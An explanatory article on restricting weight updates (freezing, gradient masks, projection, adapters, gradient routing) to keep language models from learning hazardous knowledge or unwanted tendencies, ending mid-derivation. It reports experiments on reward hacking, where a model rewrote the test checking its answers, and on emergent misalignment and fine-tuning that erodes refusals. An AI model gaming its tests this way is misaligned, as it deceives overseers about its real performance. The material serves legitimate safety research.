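# Can restricting where weights update stop a model from learning a behavior?

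## What it means to restrict a weight update

A neural network is a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and ordinary training lets each example change nearly all of them. Several research groups have tried to restrict each example to changing only certain weights, or to moving the weights only in certain directions. This matters for AI safety because training data contains information a developer would rather keep out of the finished model, such as methods for making pathogens, and training by reward can produce unwanted habits, such as cheating on tests. A developer who could control where in the network this knowledge and these habits are stored might be able to keep the model from learning them, or remove them later.

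### One update step, and four ways to restrict it

Training repeats one small operation. The network makes a prediction for an example, and a formula called the loss converts the error into a single number, lower for better predictions. Calculus then gives the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. An update step moves every weight a little way against its slope:

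new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Developers train language models this way mostly on next-token prediction, which means guessing the next word or word fragment of a text. They call the first long run on broad text pre-training, and a later, shorter run on narrower material fine-tuning.

The simplest restriction is freezing, where the developer picks some weights and leaves them out of every update, whatever the training example. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) compared efficient ways of adapting language models, and one of its baselines froze all but the last two layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

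With a gradient mask, which weights are frozen depends on the training example. The developer computes the gradient as usual, then sets chosen parts of it to zero for chosen examples before the update. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask to reserve some of a network's weights for unwanted material. Text labeled "unwanted" changes only those weights. The whole network still helps predict that text, because the mask affects only the update.

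Gradient projection restricts the direction of an update rather than which weights it can change. A gradient is like an arrow in a space with one axis for each weight, and projection removes the arrow's component along certain directions. Every weight can still change, but not in those combinations. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) used an early version to keep a network from losing an old task while it learned a new one. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, explain why this works. If g is the old task's gradient and the weights move by −ηu, the old task's loss changes by −η(g·u), plus terms of order η². When g and u are perpendicular, g·u is zero, so the old task's loss stays the same to a first approximation, though the η² terms can add up over thousands of steps. To block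 an unwanted behavior, a developer applies the same algebra to the directions that would teach it.

The remaining option is to freeze the entire network and train only a small addition, called an adapter. In LoRA, the common kind of adapter, Hu and colleagues replace a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and only they are trained. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Subtracting BA after training restores the original weights exactly. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, an adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

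Researchers also combine projection and masking. The unlearning method in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) first projects the gradient away from directions that matter for useful abilities, then masks it so that only selected weights change. Applying the mask second can partly undo the protection from the projection. For example, the vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), but setting its second entry to zero gives (1, 0), which is not.

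### A model with two weights

Suppose a model predicts (w1 + w2)x when the correct answer is x. Both weights start at 0, so the model at first outputs 0 for every input, and the behavior it can learn is to return its input. Let x be 1, the loss be half the squared error, and the learning rate η be 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is then w1 + w2 − 1.

In ordinary training, the first step raises both weights to 0.5, so they sum to 1 and the model is correct. If we instead freeze w1 at 0 and start again, the other weight goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and on toward 1. Learning takes longer, but the finished model makes the same predictions, with the behavior now entirely in the unfrozen weight.

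Ablation means removing part of a network or setting it to zero. Here, it means setting w2 to 0 after training.

| Training | w1 and w2 afterwards | Output for x = 1 | Output once w2 is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights free | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| w1 frozen | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output reaches 0 only if we both freeze w1 and delete w2. Deleting w2 without freezing w1 leaves half the behavior, and freezing w1 without deleting w2 leaves all of it. Because this model sees just one kind of example, a gradient mask on w1 would give the same numbers as freezing it. An adapter would too, with w1 as the original network and w2 as the addition.

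Projection can give a different result because the gradient in this model always lies along (1, 1). A projection that removes that direction leaves no update, so the model never learns. If the developer removes any other direction, even one close to (1, 1), some of the gradient remains and the model still reaches the right answer, but more slowly. The right direction is obvious with two weights, but in a network with billions of weights, the gradient changes direction during training, and a developer has to find all the directions that matter.

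### Three meanings of "stop"

Stopping a model from learning a behavior can mean that the behavior never appears during a training run in which the developer makes every update, even in a version nobody releases. In the two-weight model, projection along (1, 1) meets this standard, but freezing w1 does not.

A weaker claim is that the deployed model lacks the behavior. The developer still controls all the updates, and may also delete part of the network before release. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training produced a behavior and deleting part of the network then almost eliminated it. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, and the model could earn full reward by rewriting the test that checked its answer. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead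 of doing the task is called reward hacking. The original weights stayed frozen while two adapters learned, and attempts that a monitor flagged as hacks updated only one of the adapters. With both adapters in place, the model hacked on up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the adapter updated by the flagged attempts, the rate fell to nearly zero.

The most demanding claim is that the deployed model still lacks the behavior after someone else trains it further. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and update them however they like, and *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) points out that nobody can patch a released model afterwards. If the company keeps the model on its servers and lets customers fine-tune it there, customers choose the data but the company runs the updates. The company can then remove hazardous knowledge again before serving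 the model, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes using its own removal method this way.

The two-weight model fails this last standard. After the freeze and the deletion, both weights are back at 0. If someone then trains w1 on the same examples, it will go to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, exactly as w2 did. After perfect deletion, relearning the behavior takes as much training as learning it did the first time. A developer who wants relearning to take more training needs some other method.

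### Knowledge, skill and tendency

The "behavior" these experiments remove can be knowledge (such as facts about viruses), a skill (such as writing Spanish), or a tendency (such as flattering the user or hacking the reward). Knowledge and skill concern what a model can do, while tendency concerns what it does when it could have done otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes a similar distinction between capabilities and propensities. In the tests reported in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in predictable ways.

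This distinction affects how well removal methods work. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) took a training objective designed to remove dangerous knowledge and applied it to toxic language. It reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while an objective they designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. They suggest that models recall facts through a fairly structured mechanism, while the tendency to use toxic language is spread over many layers. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, so the explanation may not hold for all models, but the gap is reason enough not to assume that a method that removes knowledge of biology will also remove dishonesty.

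### Unlearning and its tests

Most of the restrictions above act while the model is learning. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it loses a piece of knowledge or a skill. This requires a forget set, the data whose effects should be absent from the final model, and a retain set, the data whose effects should stay. A good result is a high loss on the forget set with little change on the retain set. Experiments on restricted updates use the same two terms and often include an unlearning method for comparison.

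That method is usually RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) lists among the most widely used. Inside a language model, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's representation. RMU works on the representations h at one chosen layer, and Atil and colleagues give its loss in two parts:

- for tokens from the forget set, ‖h − c·u‖², where u is a random direction, fixed in advance, and c is a scale;
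- for tokens from the retain set, ‖h − h₀‖², where h₀ is the representation in a frozen copy of the original model.

The total is the forget part plus α times the retain part. As training lowers this total, the model's representations of passages about virology, for example, all move toward one meaningless point, while its representations of ordinary text stay where they were. Li and colleagues introduced an early form of the method, called CUT, which pushed representations toward those of a "novice" in the subject. They updated only three neighboring layers, so even this standard method restricts where the weights change.

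The same paper introduced the usual test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of several thousand four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores 25%. To avoid spreading dangerous information, the question writers covered its precursors and related topics and left out the most sensitive items. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though its knowledge of introductory virology suffered badly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high WMDP score does not prove a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working procedure.

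A low score is also ambiguous, because the facts may be gone from the weights or may still be there but no longer retrievable with a plain question. Relearning tests address this by fine-tuning the model on the removed material and measuring how fast the ability returns. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), small datasets are often enough to restore what a model had supposedly forgotten. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) splits the forget set into 80% and 20% shares with as little overlap in content as possible, unlearns both, fine-tunes on the larger share, and then tests the model on the smaller one. The fine-tuning text contains little about the held-out facts, so if the model can now answer questions about them, the knowledge had probably been there all along. Shilov and colleagues instead measure the attacker's effort by counting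 the tokens of forget text that fine-tuning needs to return the loss to the level of a normally trained model.

Some of the experiments involve mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models that Sondej and colleagues test, has 15.7 billion weights and uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. Ordinary training does not guarantee that any one expert holds any one subject, so an unwanted skill may not be confined to particular experts.

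### Four views

Researchers disagree about what restricted updates can achieve, partly because they have different meanings of "stop" in mind.

One view is that such limits only move the behavior to other weights or directions, as in the two-weight model before the deletion. An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) fits this view well. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and projecting a suspect set of directions out of the gradient did not change how often this happened (26.6% against 26.7%). Removing the corresponding directions from the model's internal representations during fine-tuning reduced the rate from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior.

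Another approach lets the model learn the behavior but tries to confine it to one part of the network, which the developer can then delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this with gradient masks that depend on the training example.

Supporters of tamper-resistant safeguards believe developers can train a model so that its safeguards survive later changes to its weights, no matter who makes those changes.

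The remaining view is that the material must be kept out of training altogether, because material left out of training cannot stay hidden in the network or resurface later. This is the argument for data filtering, which removes unwanted documents before training starts and therefore depends on finding them.

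## The view that restricted updates only move the behavior

People who hold this view expect a restriction on weight updates to change which part of the network produces a behavior, and perhaps how long the behavior takes to learn, but not whether the network learns it. A large network can usually produce the same outputs with many different weight settings, so a rule that excludes some of those settings leaves others available. Gradient descent then moves toward the remaining settings, because each step follows the slope in the directions the rule still allows.

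### Many weight settings, one behavior

The surplus of settings has a known size in simple cases. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that when a network has n weights and fewer data points, d, the settings that fit the data perfectly usually form a smooth surface with n − d dimensions. In the two-weight model, the smallest example, one data point leaves a line of solutions, w1 + w2 = 1. With a million weights and 10,000 data points, the surface has 990,000 dimensions. Freezing a weight typically removes one dimension, so freezing half the network would still leave 490,000.

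This count shows that there is plenty of room, but not that training can reach it. With some weights frozen, there may be no setting of the others that lies on the surface, just as no point on the line x = 2 lies on the circle x² + y² = 1. According to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), the theorem also requires a squared-error loss, smooth activation functions and, in some cases, a tiny change to the data. Even then the surface may be empty, although it certainly exists if the last hidden layer has more units than there are data points. Language models usually have fewer weights than pre-training tokens, so the theorem is only suggestive for pre-training. It is a better guide to fine-tuning on a small dataset.

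### Why a projected step still lowers the loss

The rest of the argument concerns what happens at each step. Let g be the gradient and P the projection that removes the blocked directions. The weights then move by −ηPg instead of −ηg. By the first-order formula given earlier, the loss changes by about −η(g·Pg). The projection splits g into a kept part, Pg, and a removed part that is perpendicular to it, so g·Pg is just the squared length of the kept part:

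change in loss ≈ −η‖Pg‖²

This number is never positive, and it is zero only when the projection removes the whole gradient. *ONG* (2025) cites the same property for Orthogonal Gradient Descent, the early projection method, in which every update is still a descent direction. A small enough learning rate makes the η² terms negligible. The same formula applies to freezing weights and masking gradients, because setting some coordinates to zero is also a projection.

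How much a block slows learning depends on the share of the squared gradient that it removes. For blocks chosen at random, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that a random direction in n dimensions has about k/n of its squared length in any fixed set of k perpendicular directions. If a developer blocks 1,000 random directions out of a million, about 99.9% of the squared gradient is left, and the first step lowers the loss by almost as much as before. To halve that reduction, the developer would have to block 500,000 directions.

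A developer who studies the gradient first can slow learning much more than one who blocks random directions. If the blocked directions hold 90% of the squared gradient, the first step reduces the loss a tenth as much as an unrestricted step would. If that share held throughout, the loss would still fall, but training would need roughly ten times as many steps, or a learning rate ten times higher where the curvature allowed it.

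### Most of the gradient is not most of the learning

In practice the slowdown can be much smaller than this estimate. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient of an image classifier lies mostly in the few directions where the loss curves most sharply, about as many as there are classes. This suggests that a developer could halt training on a ten-class problem by blocking ten directions.

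Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, removed the sharp directions from each update, and training went as well as with the full update. When they kept only the sharp directions, the loss stopped falling. The loss surface can be pictured as a steep-sided valley. The gradient points mostly across the valley, so steps along it bounce from side to side, and the useful movement comes from the small part of each step that runs along the floor.

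Later work repeats the result in other settings. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), small image classifiers trained without the sharp directions often performed as well as or better than those trained normally, though some runs became unstable at high learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. A developer who blocks the directions where a behavior's gradient is largest may therefore still allow most of the learning to happen.

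A model can also learn with very few directions left open. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a language model with 7 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers. Each number scales a fixed random matrix, and the combined matrices adjust the frozen weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct answer, raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91% with 13 numbers and to 95% with 120. Training on written solutions raised it to only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

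Morris and colleagues' explanation is that a reward carries only a few bits of information, nearly all of them relevant, whereas a written solution also contains details the model has to store. They add that similar problems may have appeared in this model family's pre-training data, in which case the 13 numbers mostly brought out a skill the model already had. That possibility makes the result more relevant to unwanted tendencies, because reward hacking also arises from training on rewards, and a model that can already rewrite a test may need only a small update to start doing it.

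It does matter whether the open directions stay the same. In *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020) trained networks in small random sets of directions and got significantly better results when they drew a new set at every step. Changing the block during training would probably also let a model learn more of the behavior, because a direction closed at one step may be open at the next.

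### When the argument fails

The formula allows one exception, when Pg is zero. The step is then zero, however large the full gradient is. This happened in the two-weight model with projection along (1, 1). A larger network can also reach this point partway through training, once it can no longer lower the loss by moving in the open directions.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, produced this failure in a real but very small network, with 4,810 weights, that learned to read handwritten digits. They calculated how each final weight depended on all the initial ones, and found about 3,000 directions, more than 60% of the total, along which training left the weights almost unchanged. When they allowed updates only in those directions, the network made no progress. Yet about 300 other directions, along which training shrinks differences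 between starting points, were enough for effective learning, so which directions a developer blocks matters far more than how many.

Two features of this experiment make it hard to turn into a safety method. To find the directions, Belrose and Scherlis had to differentiate through an entire training run, which takes memory that grows with the square of the number of weights. The unused directions also depended strongly on the images but only weakly on their labels, so blocking all the useful directions would have kept the network from learning almost anything about those images, right or wrong. If language models behave similarly, blocking enough directions to keep a model from learning dangerous virology could also keep it from learning harmless facts from the same texts.

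Training can also end before the behavior appears. Suppose that without a block, each step removes 1% of the remaining loss on some unwanted task. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the original loss is left. With a block that makes learning ten times slower, 61% is left, and the model may show little of the behavior. Other parts of the training objective can slow learning further if they push the unblocked weights in the opposite direction. A slowdown is therefore a useful defense when the developer decides how long training lasts, but a weak one against someone who has the weights and can keep training.

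### Gradients turn as the weights move

The argument so far depends on the block working as designed. One reason the block may not is that gradients change direction during training. Suppose two weights, a and b, start at 0, and b controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. The training loss is −a − ab, and the learning rate is 0.1. At the start the slope along b is zero, so the task looks harmless, and the first step moves only a, to 0.1. This changes the slope along b to −0.1, so the second step moves b to 0.01, and the third moves it to 0.03.

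Springer and colleagues generalize this. If θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient at the start and t for training time, the weights move by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Even if g has no component along the directions that refusals depend on, Hg can have one, and then the weights drift into those directions in proportion to t². Near the starting point, the damage to refusals grows with the square of that drift, which suggests a rate of t⁴: slow at first, then sudden. From this they conclude that "first-order defenses are insufficient", including projection.

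The drift theorem doesn't prove all of that, because it only covers ordinary training that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions. If the developer projects a fixed set of blocked directions out of every step, b in the example never changes, and a network's weights never move along those directions. The t⁴ rate is also uncertain, because the proof subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

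Experiments by Springer and colleagues don't settle the matter either. The team confirmed that training on harmless data can make a model's answers more harmful. After full fine-tuning on 100 math problems, the harmfulness of one small model's answers rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, while another's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. But the team ran no projected training, and it did not measure the curvature term, which would have taken too much computation.

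A leak remains even when the developer projects every step, because the sensitive directions can change during training. Suppose two weights, a and b, start at zero, and refusals stay intact as long as b equals a². At the start only b matters, because a² barely changes when a is near zero, so the developer blocks changes to b. Training then moves a to 0.5. Keeping refusals intact would now require b to be 0.25, but the block has held it at 0, so refusals have weakened even though no step moved along the direction that mattered at the start.

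There is evidence that real models change in this way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measured which weights a model's safety behavior was most sensitive to, before and after harmless fine-tuning. By the second measurement, the sensitivity had become concentrated in late layers, which turn the model's internal recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that a network trained with this method forgets nothing in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealized setting where the gradients of the outputs stay constant throughout training. The paper also found that in practice these gradients change, and that the changes matter.

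The obvious remedy is to recompute the blocked directions during training, but this can lower the model's performance on other tasks. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) studied subspace tuning, which protects the strongest directions of each weight matrix so that a model keeps its old skills. When they recomputed those directions every ten steps while training on finance questions, accuracy on the new task rose from 73.0% to 75.3%, but the average score on general tests fell from 82.3 to 75.7. Recomputing protects the model as it currently is, including any damage that has already happened, and can unblock directions that mattered to the original model.

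### Adam can undo a projection

The other leak comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a step. Most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. Because Adam rescales each weight separately and a blocked direction usually combines many weights, the step can move the model along that direction even when the gradient has no component along it.

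Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (4, 3), and the developer blocks the direction (1, 2). Subtracting the gradient's component in that direction, 2 × (1, 2), leaves (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2). But on the first step, Adam's rescaling reduces each coordinate to its sign, so (2, −1) becomes (1, −1). This vector is no longer perpendicular to (1, 2), and a tenth of its squared length lies in the blocked direction.

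Projecting after Adam instead of before it fixes this. If Adam receives the full gradient (4, 3), its step is (1, 1), and projecting that step gives (0.4, −0.2), which is again perpendicular to (1, 2). With plain gradient descent the order makes no difference, because the step is just a multiple of the gradient.

Chavan and colleagues tested the options on a language model with half a billion weights. They trained it for 60 Adam steps to complete eight short prompts, such as one about the capital of France, while protecting 99% of the strongest directions in each matrix. They then measured how much of the weight change landed in protected directions and how much the model's loss on four unrelated sentences rose from its starting value of about 2.8.

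| What they projected | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences | Weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient, before Adam | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and Adam's step | 3.28 | 0% |
| Adam's step only | 0.13 | 0% |

Projecting only the gradient let more than two thirds of the change through. Projecting twice stopped this but did more damage, because the first projection had removed most of the gradient's length before Adam calculated its step sizes. Anyone who reports that a gradient projection failed to stop a behavior should therefore check the applied steps first, since the updates may never have been restricted.

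In all four cases the model still learned its eight completions almost perfectly, with a final training loss of about 0.00001. The open directions were enough even where the block was exact, so the leak does not undermine the redundancy argument.

Gradient masks avoid this problem because they act on whole weights, and a zero gradient stays zero when Adam rescales it. They have a smaller problem, which is that Adam's running average keeps a weight moving for some steps after a mask cuts off its gradient. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each group of weights a separate optimizer, so training can skip a group's update entirely.

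### Tools designed to let learning continue

Researchers in continual learning, the study of how a network can learn one task after another, developed most of these restrictions. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task tends to overwrite the weights that an old task depends on. PackNet, from 2018, restricts which individual weights can update. It removes the least important weights of a trained network by setting them to zero, freezes the rest, and trains the removed weights on the next task.

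Orthogonal Gradient Descent instead protects directions, using stored gradients of the network's outputs on old examples. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* assumes that the old data is no longer available when the new task begins, so the method cannot recalculate these gradients as the weights change. Storing them also takes a lot of memory. Singh and colleagues note that the memory needed is the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, storing 1,000 gradients would take 8 trillion numbers.

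Gradient Projection Memory saves space by storing the main directions of the inputs that reach each layer during the old task. If x is one of these inputs and the update ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0, the layer's output for x does not change.

All three methods close off part of the network to new learning, so they work only if the rest is large enough to learn in. Results from subspace tuning suggest that it can be very small. With 99% of the strongest directions protected on both the input and the output side, a square weight matrix keeps only one ten-thousandth of its independent directions open. Chavan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model this way on science problems for five passes through the data. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 60.2% to 85.4%, against 76.1% with unrestricted fine-tuning. Its average on general tests slipped from 81.0 to 80.1, whereas unrestricted fine-tuning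 cut it to 47.1. The one exception they found was an older 7-billion-weight model, which could not learn its science task until they lowered the protected share to 90%.

These results are strong evidence that a model can still learn a new skill under a large block on its weight updates, but the blocks were not aimed at that skill. Chavan and colleagues blocked directions that mattered to the original weights, whereas a developer who wants to prevent a behavior would block the directions through which the model learns it. Nadaf did try an aimed block, projecting out suspect directions, and the rate of misaligned answers did not change.

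Another way to restrict updates is to freeze the weights that refusals depend on. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) lists several studies in which this did not keep models safe. In one of them, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), freezing helped only when the fine-tuning set had ten examples and more than half of the safety-critical neurons were frozen. The suggested explanation is that fine-tuning creates "alternative pathways" around the frozen neurons.

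## The view that a behavior can be confined to one part and deleted

Researchers who try to confine a behavior agree that a network prevented from learning it in one place will usually learn it in another. They see this as useful, because a developer who chooses where the network learns the behavior knows which weights to delete afterwards. Cloud and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't require understanding the whole network, and that it may be enough to control the few parts that matter for safety, such as those involved in hazardous knowledge or deception.

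The alternative is to train normally and search for the weights behind the behavior afterward. Cloud and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers pruned a concept out of a trained network and the network quickly relearned it. They suggest that the exact set of weights is very hard to identify after training, so the pruning may have missed some.

If we choose in advance where the model will learn a behavior, we have to keep the retain part from learning it too, and the retain part has to keep working after we delete the forget part. The two-weight model avoided both problems because we froze one weight and had nothing else to preserve. But in a language model, the same weights help with dangerous virology, ordinary biology and grammar.

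### How gradient routing works

Cloud and colleagues published gradient routing in October 2024. It changes how a network calculates its gradients. Training software treats a network as a web of small calculations, each passing its result to later ones, and finds the gradients by working backward from the loss. If a value v feeds into several later values, the slope of the loss with respect to v is the sum, over each later value u, of

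(slope of the loss with respect to u) × (slope of u with respect to v)

Gradient routing multiplies every term in this sum by a number α, which the developer chooses for each connection and each training example:

routed slope at v = Σ α × (routed slope at u) × (slope of u with respect to v)

If every α is 1, training proceeds as usual. An α of 0 stops the learning signal from passing back along a connection. A negative α reverses the signal, which pushes the weights behind that connection toward predicting the example worse. Like any gradient mask, α doesn't change the network's prediction for the example.

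The code takes one extra line per layer, which splits the layer's output into two shares, mask × output and (1 − mask) × output, and adds them back together. A stop-gradient operation treats the (1 − mask) share as a constant, so the sum equals the original output but gradients pass back only through the mask × output share. Developers can use one mask for many examples. In a typical removal experiment, one mask covers the whole forget set, another covers the retain set, and both apply at only a few layers.

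### Handwritten digits in separate halves

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. They used images of handwritten digits and a code of 32 numbers. Gradients from images of 0 to 4 could flow back only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. A single decoder learned to rebuild every digit from all 32 numbers.

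To test whether the bottom half still contained information about 0 to 4, the team trained a new decoder, which they call a certificate, to rebuild all ten digits from the bottom half alone, without letting its training change the code. Blanking out the top half and checking the original decoder's output would not have been enough, because that decoder might fail only because it had never been trained on such a code. If a decoder trained for this purpose still can't draw a 3, the information is probably missing.

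The table gives the certificate's average error per pixel under several kinds of training. "Penalties" are extra terms in the loss. The main one grows with the size of the numbers in the code, which discourages the network from using unnecessary numbers.

| How the team trained the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| With penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
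| On images of 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| With gradient routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| With gradient routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |

With both routing and penalties, the certificate produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4 but reconstructed 5 to 9 well. With routing alone, the bottom half was useless for reconstructing either group.

Filtering the training data may not keep a network from learning what was filtered out. The autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9 still produced a code from which the certificate could rebuild 0 to 4 almost perfectly, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Adding a penalty to this filtered training raised the error on 0 to 4 to 0.27. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" for a network and say that it took heavy penalties and a specific setup. When they repeated the experiment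 with a classifier of 100 kinds of photographs, the halves also separated, but the classifier became noticeably less accurate. An unwanted behavior is probably easier to confine when it shares less with the rest of what the network does.

### From one word to a topic

Most language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers for each token. Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer with 303 million weights and reserved one number in that list for California. Whenever the next word to predict was "California", they masked the gradient on all the other numbers in layers 6 to 18.

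After training, the researchers looked for the tokens whose predictions depended most on the reserved number. Variants of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds appeared further down the list. None of these had its own mask. When the researchers shifted the reserved number by 30 as the model generated text, four of five samples mentioned California, and the fifth was about the vagus nerve.

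Cloud and colleagues explain the spread to related words as absorption. Once the reserved number carries a signal such as "this text is about California", the model can also use it to predict "Sacramento". That reduces the error on those texts, so there is less pressure to learn the same signal elsewhere. Absorption matters most when some unwanted examples are unlabeled, because what the model learns from them may still end up in the reserved part.

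Researchers tested Expand, Route, Ablate, a three-step removal method, on a transformer with 28 million weights trained on 400,000 children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total.

1. Expand: they added 64 new neurons to each of the first five layers.
2. Route: they trained the model from scratch on all the stories. For words typical of the forget set, they reduced the gradient to the original neurons in those five layers, but not to the new ones. The word "tree" received a mask of −0.75 and "the" a mask of 1, with most words in between.
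3. Ablate: they deleted the new neurons and then trained briefly on 64 retain stories, usually for two steps or fewer, to repair the damage.

When every story about trees was labeled as data to forget, deleting the extra neurons from the routed model raised the loss on those stories, but also on other stories. Deleting the same neurons from a control model trained without routing had almost no effect. RMU raised the loss on stories about trees more than routing did.

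The models also differed when the team asked them to continue a story about a big oak tree. A model trained without any of the forget stories wrote fluently but treated the tree as a character: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The model with deleted neurons wrote "So one day it got a yummy" and continued in broken sentences, which suggests that it lacked more than knowledge of trees.

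The negative mask might cause this, since it trains the original neurons to make words like "tree" less likely. Cloud and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation, though they describe their measurements as preliminary. Their model had a higher loss than the filtered model on forget-story words without a special mask, and a lower loss on the masked words. One would expect the reverse if the method only suppressed particular words.

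They also tried the method on a model with 700 million weights, using masks for just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting 80 neurons in each of eight layers raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, which they wanted to preserve. The damage was greater on biology text only after they repaired the model with thousands of web passages and then retrained it on two biology documents. That comparison favors the method because the repair set was much larger.

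### Deleting a tendency

Most of these experiments remove knowledge, but Cloud and colleagues expect tendencies to raise different problems. Confining the skill of hacking is hard because a security researcher and a criminal hacker need much the same skills. Confining the tendency to use it for harm might be easier, because that tendency could depend on a smaller, more separate part of the network.

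Deleting the part is then the harder step. If it determined the model's choices in certain situations, another part must now determine them, and the choices may be poor because that other part never handled those situations during training. Ordinary repair training could improve them, but it could also bring the tendency back. This risk is smaller when the deleted part held knowledge rather than a tendency, because a developer can repair the model on harmless text.

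A toy experiment produced a mild version of the problem. An agent on a small grid learned to walk to "diamond" and "ghost" squares, with a separate module for each. After the team switched off the ghost module, the agent almost never headed for a ghost. It still walked into ghosts on the shortest path to a diamond, because removing its tendency to seek them had not given it a tendency to avoid them.

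### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues revised the method in December 2025 and called it selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a forget part in every layer of a transformer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of units that process each token separately. In their largest experiment, the forget part of each layer consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units.

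The method divides the training data into three groups and treats each one differently.

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that update |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget | All | Forget part only |
| Labeled retain | Retain part only | Retain part only |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The developer switches the forget part off for ordinary text labeled as retain, which trains the retain part to work without it. The switched-off units don't contribute to the prediction, so training on this text doesn't update them. If the forget part were active for all text, the rest of the network would come to rely on it, and deleting it would break abilities the developer wants to keep.

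The other change is what the mask applies to. The earlier version masks activations, the values that units pass on, whereas SGTM masks the gradients of the weights themselves. To see the difference, take a single unit that computes h = w × x from an input x and passes it on to the next weight, v, which adds v × h to the layer's output. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output, then

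gradient for w = δ × v × x

gradient for v = δ × h

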